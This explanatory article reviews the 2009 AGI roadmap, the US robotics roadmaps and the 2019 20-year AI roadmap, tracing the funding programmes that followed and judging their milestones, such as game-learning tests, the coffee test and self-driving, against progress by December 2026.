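# Community research roadmaps for artificial intelligence and AGI since 2009

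## What are these roadmaps, who wrote them, and what did they lead to?

A technology roadmap is a plan that works back from a goal to the steps needed to reach it. It sets out the research each step needs and, often, the year the step should be complete. The semiconductor industry made roadmaps famous. From the early 1990s, its companies published shared targets for future chips so that makers of chips, machines and materials could prepare for the same year. A community roadmap applies the idea to a field of research. Many researchers draft it together through workshops and public comment, and no one company or agency owns the result. Its milestones are capabilities or resources that should exist by a stated point on the way to the goal.

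Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics have made three notable attempts at a roadmap since 2009. That year, a small group set out to chart a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant a system with the broad range of general intelligence found in humans. American roboticists also published the first of a series of national roadmaps for their field. In 2019, two of the main American computing research organizations produced a 20-year plan for AI as a whole.

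Researchers tend to guard their freedom to choose their own problems, so a common plan needs some justification. One reason for a plan is that agreed goals and shared tests help researchers compare their progress. AI is divided into subfields such as vision, language and planning, each with its own tests, and people who build very different systems have trouble telling whose is ahead. The other reason is money, which the planners openly acknowledge. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an arm of the Computing Research Association, sponsored both the robotics and the 20-year plans. Gil and Selman (2019) write in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* that the CCC exists to set out research visions and explain their importance to policymakers. They also list what other countries were spending: 3 billion euros in Germany, 1.5 billion in France, and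 a billion dollars a year for a planned national laboratory in China. The roboticists timed their 2016 edition to appear eight days before the US presidential election.

The milestones were written partly for budget officials, so they had to be ambitious enough to deserve funding and near enough to be believable. Neither requirement has much to do with whether they are accurate forecasts.

### The three efforts

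| | AGI roadmap | US robotics roadmaps | 20-year AI roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveners | Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel | CCC, with Henrik Christensen as lead editor | CCC and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) |
| Dates | Workshop October 2009, paper 2012 | 2009, with new editions in 2013, 2016 and 2020 | Workshops November 2018 to January 2019, report August 2019 |
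| Participants | 12 authors | More than 150 authors (2016); 79 workshop participants (2020) | 91 researchers |
| Horizon | Human-level AGI, no year given | 5, 10 and 15 years (2009 edition) | 20 years, to 2040 |
| Dated milestones? | No | Yes | Yes |

The AGI effort was the smallest and least official. Its workshop took place at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, and Sam Adams and eleven co-authors published the results in *AI Magazine* in 2012. They proposed seven scenarios, each a set of tasks in a specified environment, but set no timeline for them.

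The roboticists worked on a larger scale and kept updating their roadmap. The Computing Community Consortium describes the 2009 edition as a study of what robots could do for the economy in manufacturing, healthcare and services. Christensen, now at the University of California San Diego, led the later editions. The 2016 edition had more than 150 authors, according to UC San Diego's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap calls for regulation, research and education* (2016). For the 2020 edition, 79 people from industry, universities and research institutes met in Chicago, Los Angeles and Lowell, Massachusetts, in the autumn of 2019. They began by reviewing the 2016 edition and assessing progress since, and their contributions were combined at a workshop in San Diego in February 2020. A smaller update followed in April 2023.

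That robotics series was the model for the 20-year AI roadmap. According to Douglas (2020), in *CCC @ AAAS 2020*, the CCC decided in the summer of 2018 that AI should have something like the 2009 robotics document, and recruited AAAI, the field's main scientific society, as a partner. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California, then AAAI's president, and Bart Selman of Cornell, its president-elect, designed three workshops:

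- Integrated Intelligence, 14–15 November 2018, on combining separate AI skills into broader systems;
- Meaningful Interaction, 8–9 January 2019, on how people and AI systems communicate and work together;
- Self-Aware Learning, 17–18 January 2019, on learning that is robust, needs less data and can gauge its own uncertainty.

Altogether, 91 researchers took part, from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partner organisations. They split their time between the social uses of AI and its technical problems, and wrote milestones for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, leading to "stretch goals" at 20 years. The workshop leaders edited a report on each meeting and sent it to the participants.

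People outside the workshops could also comment on the report. On 28 January 2019, ten days after the last workshop, Gil and Selman presented a preliminary version to more than 500 people at a town hall during AAAI's annual conference. The CCC posted a draft executive summary on 13 March and circulated the full draft on 13 May, both for comment, before releasing the final report on 6 August. This was a thorough consultation by the standards of such documents, but it was mostly among academics. Gil and Selman observed that the large datasets, special-purpose computers and big teams of engineers were in industry at the time, and the participants' main request was, unsurprisingly, for comparable resources outside it.

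### Robotics: a programme that ran for twelve years

No government programme is known to have grown out of the AGI paper. The evidence is much stronger for the 2009 robotics roadmap. In 2011 the US government started the National Robotics Initiative (NRI), which funded basic research on robots that work cooperatively with people. The Computing Community Consortium credits the roadmap with a "key role" in the initiative's creation in one post and calls it "the basis for" the initiative in another. UC San Diego also reports that the roadmap led to the initiative.

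The programme went through three versions before the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of America's basic research, announced its end in 2022. NSF's *NRI Sunset Announcement* puts total funding at over $250 million for more than 300 projects in twelve years, or about $21 million a year and a little over $800,000 a project. NSF had already set up a successor, Foundational Research in Robotics, which accepts proposals on the same topics and on the rest of basic robotics.

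It is believable that the roadmap played a "key role" in the initiative, but "led to" is stronger than the evidence allows. The dates fit, but everyone quoted in the roadmap's favour sponsored it or employs its editor. The two NSF officials who signed the closing letter did not mention the roadmap, though such a letter has little reason to discuss origins. An account from the people who designed the initiative would be better evidence than the quotes or the letter.

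### The 2019 recommendations and what NSF built

Participants in Gil and Selman's roadmap asked for much more than the roboticists got. Their central recommendation was a national AI infrastructure with four parts. "Open AI platforms" would give researchers shared data, software, computing, a large public store of machine-readable knowledge, and test sites such as instrumented homes and hospitals. Sustained competitions would set a sequence of hard problems for the field. National AI Research Centers would spread long-term work over several universities, and "mission-driven" laboratories would develop AI inside real hospitals or schools. The participants also wanted a large training effort, and they insisted that none of this should reduce existing research grants.

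Gil and Selman proposed about $100 million a year for each centre, for at least ten years. The money would support roughly 100 full-time faculty, 50 visiting fellows, 200 AI engineers and 500 students, along with their computers.

Nine weeks after the report came out, NSF and four other federal bodies invited proposals for National AI Research Institutes. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019) offered each institute $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, with a ceiling of $4 million a year. Like the proposed centres, the institutes bring several organisations together around a long-term theme and train students, but each has at most a twenty-fifth of the annual budget and is guaranteed for about half as long. Writing for the CCC, Wright (2019), in *New NSF Solicitation for National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes!*, called them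 "considerably less ambitious" than the roadmap's centres, blamed the budget climate, and hoped they might be a down payment.

Later funding has increased the number of institutes rather than their size. NSF named the first group in August 2020. In a later round, NSF and its partners provided $140 million for seven more, and Scientific Computing World reported that this brought total investment to nearly half a billion dollars, which is half the ten-year cost of one roadmap centre. In July 2025 NSF, with the companies Capital One and Intel, announced another $100 million for five institutes and a hub to connect the network. Three of the five were renewals from the 2020 group, so the better institutes may get about the ten years of funding the roadmap wanted, if they win a second competition halfway through. Griffin (2026), in *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes*, a post on a grant-services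 company's blog, counts 29 institutes in all. If that is right, and each one received the original maximum of $4 million a year, the entire network would cost $116 million a year, slightly more than one centre under the roadmap's plan.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the closest equivalent to the open platforms. It gives researchers access to computing, data, models and software from government and private providers, and began as a pilot in 2024. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reported that by September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 company and nonprofit partners. NSF was then setting up an operations centre to run the resource's portal, train its users and move suitable parts of the pilot into permanent infrastructure. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which leads the centre, is to receive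 $35 million over five years for this coordination, while the providers supply the computing.

NAIRR comes closer to the roadmap's goal of shared access than to its goal of shared ownership. Gil and Selman's participants wanted resources under open licences that anyone could inspect, reuse and extend, and they worried about public repositories that had ended up in commercial hands. NAIRR depends on contributions from companies, so some of what it lets researchers use may remain private. Other parts of the proposed platform have appeared in separate programmes. NSF announced $83 million for shared research data systems in 2026, and it has also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs.

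In autumn 2026, NSF still listed both the institutes and the NAIRR pilot among its major AI activities. The list is now headed NSF's *Super Intelligence*, because an executive order that September directed agencies to use the term for AI. The list puts the agency's AI investment at over $700 million a year, which would pay for seven roadmap centres with nothing left over. The signs are mixed on whether existing grants are being protected. NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed raising AI spending from $636 million in 2024 to $655 million, but cutting the share of its computing directorate, the agency's largest funder of AI, from $342 million to $285 million.

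### How much credit the 2019 roadmap deserves

The CCC has claimed some influence for its roadmap. Douglas pointed to the 2019 call for institutes as evidence of impact, because it cited the roadmap. Wright (2020), in *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes*, introduced the first awards by recalling the recommendation for national centres. NSF itself credited the roadmap less directly. In the call's opening pages, it based the programme on the government's 2019 strategic plan for AI research, which it described as "informed by visioning activities in the scientific community". In its covering message, reposted in UC Davis' *NSF news*, NSF cited a presidential order of February 2019 and the strategic plan, then added that the call came "on the heels of" a community visioning effort, but did not say that the effort led to the call.

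Nine weeks is also very little time for five federal bodies to design a joint programme from a finished report. They could have worked from the drafts, which were public from March, but the programme's themes only modestly support that possibility. NSF's first six themes included trustworthy AI, which matches one of the roadmap's two sample centres, but not integrated intelligence, the other sample and the subject of a whole workshop. Four of the six were fields of application: farming, education, chemistry and physics.

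NSF grants paid for the roadmap, which makes its influence even harder to judge. NSF partly followed the advice, but it may have been persuaded or may have been gathering support for something it already meant to do. Probably it was some of each. The roadmap helped make the case for institutes, but nobody has shown that they would not exist without it.

The roadmap's link to NAIRR is weaker still, because other people asked for the resource and Congress acted. In March 2020 John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford called for a national research cloud to give academics the computing power they lacked. Li had also co-led the roadmap's workshop on learning, so the two groups of advocates are hard to separate. The National AI Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021, set up a task force to plan the resource and gave the institutes a legal basis. An executive order of October 2023 directed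 NSF to start the pilot. The newest programmes also have other origins, and NSF presents its regional hubs as a response to a White House science report of July 2026.

### How to judge the milestones

Budgets show whether a roadmap found an audience, but not whether its authors understood where the technology was going. To judge that, we need to ask when each milestone was due, whether the capability exists as of December 2026, and whether it arrived by the method the authors proposed.

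Due dates are counted from each roadmap's base year. The 2009 robotics milestones were due in 2014, 2019 and 2024. The 20-year AI roadmap sets its stretch goals for 2040, which puts its earlier milestones in 2025, 2030 and 2035. The AGI scenarios have no due dates, so only the other two questions apply to them.

A milestone counts as *met* if the capability exists and came by the proposed route, or if it exists and the authors proposed no route. It is *met by other means* if the capability exists but a different approach produced it. For example, suppose the planners expected a machine to answer everyday questions by consulting a hand-built store of facts, and a system that learned from ordinary text now does so. They were right about the capability but wrong about the method, and a funder who had paid only for that method would have been disappointed. *Partly met* covers systems that show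 some of the capability, or all of it under easier conditions than the milestone requires. A laboratory demonstration is enough if the authors asked for a demonstration, but not if they asked for robots in ordinary homes. *Not met* means that no system has the capability; for a milestone due in 2035, this records the present position and does not count against the authors. Some milestones are *too vague to judge* because their wording gives no way to tell success from failure. These stay in the count because a milestone that nobody can check is of little use to researchers or funders.

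## How did the 2009 workshop chart a path to human-level AGI, and which of its tests have been passed?

The AGI workshop in Knoxville took some of its ideas from two earlier meetings on how to evaluate human-level AI, which John Laird and Pat Langley held in Ann Arbor in late 2008 and in Tempe in early 2009. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) thought that, technical difficulties aside, the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for comparing results. They contrasted AGI with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, and Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Neither system could do a different job unless engineers reprogrammed much of it.

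### The goal and the criteria

The group considered human intelligence too varied to measure finely, so they borrowed a practical goal from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders. Nilsson argued in 2005 that real human-level AI must be able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted a general system that could learn, and be taught, any of these jobs, rather than a separate machine for each. The sample jobs in his lecture slides on this "employment test" include computer programmer, financial examiner and housekeeping cleaner, so desk work alone would not be enough.

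For criteria, the group adapted a list from Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*. It describes eight characteristics of the environment, the tasks and the agent (C1 to C8), from which Laird and Wray derived twelve requirements for the system's design (R0 to R11). A few of them matter for what follows:

- C2 calls for a dynamic and open environment. Adams and colleagues added "open", meaning that the agent cannot rely on a fixed library of objects and events.
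- C8 gives the agent a long-term, continual existence, and R11 requires it to learn incrementally as it goes along.
- R0 rules out reprogramming for new tasks. Laird and Wray had specified a "fixed structure for all tasks", but Adams and colleagues let the structure change, even dramatically, as long as the agent makes the change itself.

Laird and Wray considered their requirements necessary but probably not sufficient. Adams and colleagues doubted that the requirements were either necessary or sufficient, but used them as a starting point.

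### A map without dates

The workshop had no clear starting point or agreed result, so its members drew a map of human development and placed their tests on it. The vertical axis shows psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages of childhood: sensing and moving (birth to 2), forming mental images and language (2 to 6), concrete logic (6 to adolescence), and abstract reasoning after that. The horizontal axis shows three ideas from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the role other people play in development: internalisation, in which speech turns into silent thought; the zone of proximal development, or what a child can do with help but not alone; and the tools of intellectual adaptation, such as books and calculators, that a culture hands down. Development runs diagonally across the map from the newborn to full human-level intelligence.

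The bottom axis is odd, because Vygotsky's ideas are not stages. A teenager with a good maths tutor, for example, is still working in a zone of proximal development. The map is a useful reminder that people learn from one another, but a poor way to measure progress.

Adams and colleagues also listed 14 competency areas, each with several subareas: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (physical action), reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modelling self and other, building and creation, and quantitative skill. They called the list intuitive and meant it mainly to guard against choosing only tasks that suit a particular test environment.

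The group deliberately left the list unordered. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning often assumed that perception and movement should come first, while those who worked with formal logic preferred to start with language and inference. Any official order would have favoured one camp, and the group wanted them all to cooperate. Adams and colleagues do not explain why they gave no dates, but it was probably because they had no way to measure how much progress was still needed.

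### Seven scenarios under six headings

Adams and colleagues promise seven scenarios but give only six their own headings. The seventh is probably Nilsson's employment test, since one of the seven labels on their finished map is "Human-Level AGI (Nilsson)" and they call the coffee test a special case of Nilsson's. They don't confirm this, and counting the robot and virtual preschools separately would also give seven.

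| Scenario | What the system must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn many unfamiliar games by playing them | Partly met |
| Preschool | Behave, as a robot or virtual agent, much like a young child among blocks, balls and teachers | Too vague to judge |
| Reading | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass its tests | Probably met by other means |
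| Story or scene comprehension | Retell a film in words, or a story as a film | Partly met |
| School | Learn alongside pupils in a real high-school class | Partly met |
| Wozniak test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Partly met |
| Employment test | Learn most jobs that people do for pay | Partly met |

### Unfamiliar games

The evidence is best for the video-game scenario, because researchers have since built very similar tests. The system was to receive only a game's picture and sound, operate the controls, and learn by experimenting what the game was about, with the score serving as pleasure or pain. Adams and colleagues thought that even *Pong* might be too hard at first.

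In early 2026, models were still far behind people at playing games. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 popular games and had 106 people play ten each, for two minutes a game. The best model, from the GPT-5.2 generation, reached 8.5% of the median human score, even though the software paused the game every second to give it time to respond.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% when it could keep only its notes. At its highest effort setting with OpenAI's software, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence of learning by experiment. But the games are turn-based and their rules never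 vary, and ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of AGI.

Ordinary games are harder for the models. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Player*, tested them on 50 web games. The best model got about 62% of the way through the tasks and completed about 41%, against 69% and 52% for people playing for the first time. These figures understate the gap, because the people played in real time while the models could pause the game before every move. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also found that agents often make progress without reaching the goal. It reports that the novice and expert scores on another popular set of games come from one person each, which is a reason for caution about claims of "human level" performance.

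*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at learning, using 20 text games with strange hidden rules (in one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted). People and agents tried each game five or ten times. The best human group had a higher peak score than the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 (84.3 to 80.1), but the agent had a higher average across all attempts (61.0 to 53.5). The agents were more consistent, while the best people tried more varied strategies and eventually found better ones.

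Each test leaves out something that the scenario required. ARC-AGI-3 has no time pressure, Jiang and colleagues supplied a guide to the controls, and Li and colleagues' games have no pictures. The scenario is therefore only partly met, but much more of it has been met than in February.

### Stories, lessons and exams

The most useful evidence on reading comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), in which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues adapted tests of human cognition to measure AI. They gave GPT-5, released in 2025, full marks for reading and writing. A model that reads like a well-educated adult should pass grade-school reading tests, so the capability very probably exists. Adams and colleagues imagined a pupil working upwards from picture books, whereas GPT-5 learned from an enormous body of text at every level. It was weaker with pictures, and got half marks for visual perception.

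The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that human exams can be misleading when machines take them, because the exams were designed to distinguish between people. This makes a machine's pass less meaningful, but it still meets the scenario's requirement.

The same evidence shows less progress on story and scene comprehension. GPT-5 scored only 4 out of 10 for vision, with some credit for interpreting images and video and some for generating them. It scored zero for long-term memory storage, which includes recalling a film later. These scores are a minimum for today's models, which are more than a year newer.

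In the school scenario, Adams and colleagues wanted to put the AI system in a real high-school classroom, as an avatar on a big screen. It could receive the lesson in symbolic form, with hidden human helpers supplying any sight or hearing it lacked. Examiners would look at how it approached problems, how it got on with the other students, and whether its presence affected their learning. AI systems can do schoolwork, and one reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but exams measure none of these things. They do not measure academic progress very well either, because a model that already knows the textbook cannot show that it learned the material in class.

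The preschool scenario has no complete set of tasks and no pass mark. Its overall aim is for the agent to show behaviour "qualitatively" similar to a young child's, though one of its sample tasks is clear: Ben moves a ball while Sam is out of the room, and the agent must say where Sam will think the ball is.

### Coffee and paid work

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a test. The robot must knock, explain itself to a householder who knows nothing about robotics, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. The researchers thought that a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week's practice, and that cheating would be hard because nobody could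 program a robot in advance for every kitchen.

The Foresight Institute's *AI*, an essay from the time of early research robots such as Willow Garage's PR2, doubted that any existing machine could come close to passing the test. It predicted usable robots in about a decade and skilful ones a decade after that. The first half of the forecast holds up fairly well. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. This covers an important part of the test, working in an unfamiliar house, but not talking to someone at the door or making coffee.

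The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a large increase in 13 months, but Nilsson's standard was *most* paid tasks, and the index covers only work that people can do remotely, which excludes his example of a housekeeping cleaner.

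### What is 50% of the way to AGI?

Adams and colleagues proposed a rough measure of progress toward human-level AGI. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the competency areas, in several scenarios, its makers could claim interesting progress. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% they would be almost there. With 14 areas, the thresholds are four, seven and thirteen, after rounding up.

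If we apply this generously, the strongest current models cover seven areas, or exactly 50%. Their game results support reasoning, planning and learning. Their reading and writing count as communication, their mathematics as quantitative skill, and their knowledge of a vast number of facts as memory. Astra also invented its own shorthand to keep track of games, which is a fair example of forming new concepts, a subarea of building and creation.

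A stricter examiner would want evidence for every subarea. Communication would then require gestures, creation would require building with physical objects, quantitative skill would require measuring with simple tools, and memory would require a lasting record of the system's own experiences. At most, the system would pass reasoning, planning and learning. That is three of 14 areas, or 21%, which is below even the lowest threshold. The result depends almost entirely on how the examiner gives credit within an area, and the group had not yet written the tasks that would settle this.

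Hendrycks and colleagues are more precise. They divide cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, and gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in two domains and at least half marks in five. If we counted whole domains, as Adams and colleagues count areas, it would score 20% if passing a domain required full marks, or 50% if it required half marks. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills, which have their own area in the 2012 list. Their website shows scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, neither of which is still a leading model.

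The more serious objection is to adding up the points at all. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system could earn nine points for speed without being able to retain anything new from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile, which is good advice for the 2012 yardstick too.

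### The big switch statement

Adams and colleagues worried that someone could pass a long list of tasks by writing a narrow program for each and adding a simple selector, which programmers call a switch statement, to choose among them. To guard against this, they included many tasks that involve learning, so that even the narrow programs would have to be fairly general.

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, noted that some researchers thought narrow AI could probably game the coffee, story, reading and video-game tests. They suggested that general intelligence might depend on many parts working together. If it needs ten components, a system with eight might be badly impaired and one with six almost useless, so a simple specialized program would beat a partly built AGI on any given test.

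Things have not turned out that way so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports leading results from one model in computer use, software engineering, science, professional work and unfamiliar games. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the best general models made over three times as much progress as earlier models trained specially for games, although the specialized models were probably much smaller. General systems that lack some human abilities are plainly useful and often outperform specialized ones.

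The worry still applies, in a different form. When ARC Prize let Astra write code, Astra built a separate set of tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted patrols' movements. This resembles a switch statement, except that the model writes the branches itself when it needs them. R0 allows that, since no programmer intervened. I would look more closely at what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store memories can reread a long transcript of past events. It will pass many memory tests this way, but the method requires a lot of computation and becomes unreliable over days or weeks of work, the timescale to which C8 and R11 apply.

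### Abilities arrived out of order

The workshop's map puts seeing and moving first and abstract reasoning last, as in a child's development. AI has progressed in nearly the opposite order. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 8 points out of 10 for general knowledge and 6 for reading and writing, but none for vision or hearing. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but only 4 for vision. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in the period when an AI system won its olympiad gold medal, the best model at reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people. Household robots are still learning to do things that toddlers and ten-year-olds do easily.

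Adams and colleagues were wise not to put the competencies in order, because each camp was half right. The logicians correctly expected language and inference to come before perception and movement. But those abilities came from deep learning, whose supporters had often expected the opposite order.

### The unwritten sequel

The 2012 paper ends by listing the remaining work: describing the scenarios in more detail, refining the competency areas, then writing the tasks and their metrics. It contains only ten sample tasks, half of them for the coffee test and none for video games, reading or stories. The full set does not seem to have followed soon afterwards. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, still described metrics for partial progress as "more controversial and problematic" than tests for the finished system.

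Other people have since taken up this work. The game researchers have built much of what the first scenario needed, and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a detailed set of cognitive tasks. In March 2026, Google DeepMind announced another cognitive framework and a public hackathon to build the tests for it (Burnell and Kelly, 2026). The accompanying paper, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, offers the framework as "a practical roadmap and an initial step", much as Adams and colleagues had offered theirs 14 years earlier.

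## What did the US robotics roadmaps expect, and what had robots achieved by 2026?

The roboticists put dates on their goals, which the AGI group never did, and they started from economic needs rather than from the technology. *A National Roadmap for Robotics* (Christensen, 2009) describes four workshops in the summer of 2008 on manufacturing and logistics, services, medicine, and emerging technologies. The organisers chose more than 140 participants, mainly from two-page proposals submitted to an open call. At each workshop, participants identified what business or society needed, what stood in the way, and what research would remove the obstacle.

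In manufacturing, robots needed to become more flexible. Kellett (2009), in *Roadmap to the Future*, an article for the robot industry's trade association, explains that industrial robots had developed in car plants, where they made huge numbers of identical products. The planners expected future customers to be smaller firms making customised goods in short runs. A robot that takes weeks to set up may pay for itself over a million identical parts, but not over fifty. In healthcare and services, the main pressure was that an ageing population would leave more people needing help and fewer workers to provide it.

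The planners used these needs to identify "critical capabilities", the things a robot must be able to do before an application becomes practical. Christensen's slides in *A Roadmap for US Robotics* show, for example, that assembly work needs production lines that engineers can quickly rearrange, which in turn requires research on planning, perception and learning. The same ten research areas support the capabilities in all three sectors, so money spent on robot perception should help hospitals as well as factories. The planners then described what each capability should look like after 5, 10 and 15 years.

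These were conditional forecasts. The next edition, *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013), calls its milestones "examples" of possible ones and says the country could reach them "with appropriate investments". These qualifications offer an excuse for any missed milestone, though not a very good one for self-driving cars, which attracted far more private money than the government spent on robotics research.

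### What each edition added

More than 160 people attended five workshops for the 2013 edition. They revised the original three chapters, added space and defence, and kept the 5-, 10- and 15-year goals. *2016 Robotics Roadmap and the National Robotics Initiative 2.0* (Matarić, 2017) reports that the 2016 edition added public safety, earth science and workforce development. The 2016 edition also discussed the legal, ethical and economic effects of automation, according to a report at the time by SSTI, an organisation that follows technology policy.

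The Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2020) is organised differently from earlier editions. Its contents list begins with social needs, then covers six practical problems (cost, small batches of varied products, safety, ease of use, set-up time and robustness), followed by research topics. Headings for 5, 10 and 15 years appear only under learning and multi-robot systems. Earlier editions set dates for tasks that a factory manager or a passenger could check, such as driving across a city, so the change made it harder to hold the planners to account.

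The Computing Community Consortium (2024) published a new full edition a year after the smaller update, under the theme "Robotics for a Better Tomorrow". The roadmap emphasised a labour shortage, with seven workers available for every ten open industrial jobs. *2024 Robotics Roadmap Now Available*, from ERVA, an engineering research alliance that helped sponsor the edition, lists advances in AI and sustainability as the roadmap's other main concerns.

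Christensen has since written a global robotics roadmap for 2025 to 2035. Robohub's *Global robotics technology roadmap* says he based it on published research, industry statistics and visits to laboratories on three continents. Unlike the 2024 edition, it did not come out of workshops, so it isn't a community roadmap in the same sense. A Chinese translation, *全球机器人技术路线图 2025-2035*, divides the future into three broad periods: 2025–2027, 2028–2031, and 2032 onwards.

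### Four sets of goals

In 2016 several of the same researchers described the roadmaps in *Next Generation Robotics* as "a metric by which to measure progress". The older editions are specific enough to use that way. The Foresight Institute's undated post *CCC / CRA Robotics Roadmap* quotes goals for assembly, driving and robot hands. These almost certainly come from the 2009 edition, because the wording differs slightly from the 2013 edition and the post puts the final step in the mid-2020s. The goals below for robots working beside people use the 2013 wording and dates.

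| Capability | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | Final step in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up basic assembly for a new product (2014, 2019, 2024) | Under 24 hours | One 8-hour shift | One hour | Partly met |
| Driving (2014, 2019, 2024) | Any modern town with clear, well-lit roads | Any city, unpaved roads and some off-road driving | Anywhere a person can drive | Not met |
| Robot hands (2014, 2019, 2024) | Simple hands that grasp firmly | Hands with tens of joints and limited dexterity | Dense touch sensing and dexterous handling of factory objects | Partly met |
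| Working beside people (2018, 2023, 2028) | Widespread use of software limits on robots' movements | Robots that respond to what people do without losing performance | Robots that adapt to people in changing workplaces | Not due until 2028 |

Some of the other goals are harder to take seriously. The 2009 roadmap called for factories to make nano-robots for delivering drugs and diagnosing disease by 2024. This goal is too vague to judge, since the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had to guess what sort of machine was meant. The 2013 roadmap also called for manufacturers to cut the energy used in a given process to 10% of its 2010 level within 15 years. That is easy to measure but hard to believe for a process like melting metal, where a good part of the energy has to go into the metal itself.

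### Driving: always ten years away

The first driving goal, due in 2014, was a vehicle that could handle "any modern town or city with clearly lit and marked roads" about as safely as a person. The vehicle was also supposed to be better than people at parallel parking, emergency braking and backing into a loading dock. The 2013 edition kept this wording, which moved the due date to 2018.

The 2013 roadmap made the later goals for self-driving cars harder. The ten-year goal in 2009 was a car that could drive in any city and on unpaved roads as safely as the average human driver. The 2013 version of that goal also required the car to cope with other vehicles breaking down, tow them away, and reach a safe state if its own sensors failed. The 15-year goal was a car that could teach itself to drive in conditions it had never met, such as extreme weather.

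The 2016 roadmap repeated the ten-year goal, with the same requirements for driving on unpaved roads and matching the safety of an average human driver, as quoted in Xconomy's *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies* (2016). This moved the due date, which had been 2019 and then 2023, to 2026.

This is odd, because Christensen said in the same month that self-driving cars were progressing faster than expected, which should have brought the goal closer. He may have been thinking of the prototypes, which had improved quickly, and he blamed a patchwork of regulations for slowing their use. But the 2009 edition's first step was already two years overdue, and nobody could yet hail a driverless taxi. According to Wikipedia's *Self-driving car*, Waymo became the first company to offer rides in them in 2020, and only within limited areas. Christensen also predicted that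 children born in 2016 would never have to learn to drive. They are ten now, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

By 2025 the evidence on safety had become fairly strong. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's record over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with that of human drivers in the same cities, and found far fewer crashes that caused injuries. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but injury crashes are common enough over that distance for a real comparison. Fatal accidents are much rarer. *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (Christensen, Amato and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the 2020 edition, put the human record at about 100 million miles between fatal accidents. At that rate, human drivers would have had roughly 0.6 fatal accidents over the distance in Waymo's study, so even if Waymo's cars had had none, that would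 be little evidence that they cause fewer deaths.

The final safety standard was strangely low. At ten years the car had to be as safe as the average driver, but at 15 years it only had to be safer and more predictable than someone who had been driving for less than a year. New drivers crash more often than average, so a car that met the ten-year standard would already have met the 15-year one.

As of late 2025, no system could drive itself everywhere, so the 2024 goal was missed. The 2014 goal is only partly met, because Waymo's service in selected cities does not show that its cars can drive in any modern town. The service is still more than a demonstration, since members of the public pay for rides with nobody in the driver's seat.

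### Setting up a robot in an hour

The 2013 roadmap repeated the 2009 assembly goals unchanged. The one-hour target was still 15 years away, so its date moved from 2024 to 2028. The target assumes "a specified industrial robot arm, tooling and auxiliary material handling devices", so the hour starts after someone has chosen the equipment. The 2013 roadmap also says that designing and installing a robot's surroundings, such as the fixtures that hold parts in place, typically costs several times as much as the robot. A factory could meet the one-hour target and still spend months preparing for a new product.

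Robots have become much easier to program. The 2013 roadmap cited Baxter, a $22,000 robot announced by Rethink Robotics in 2012, which workers could program by showing it what to do. Rethink closed in 2018, but easy programming remains a selling point. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of light robot arms, has long advertised that an untrained person can unpack an arm, mount it and program a simple first task in under an hour.

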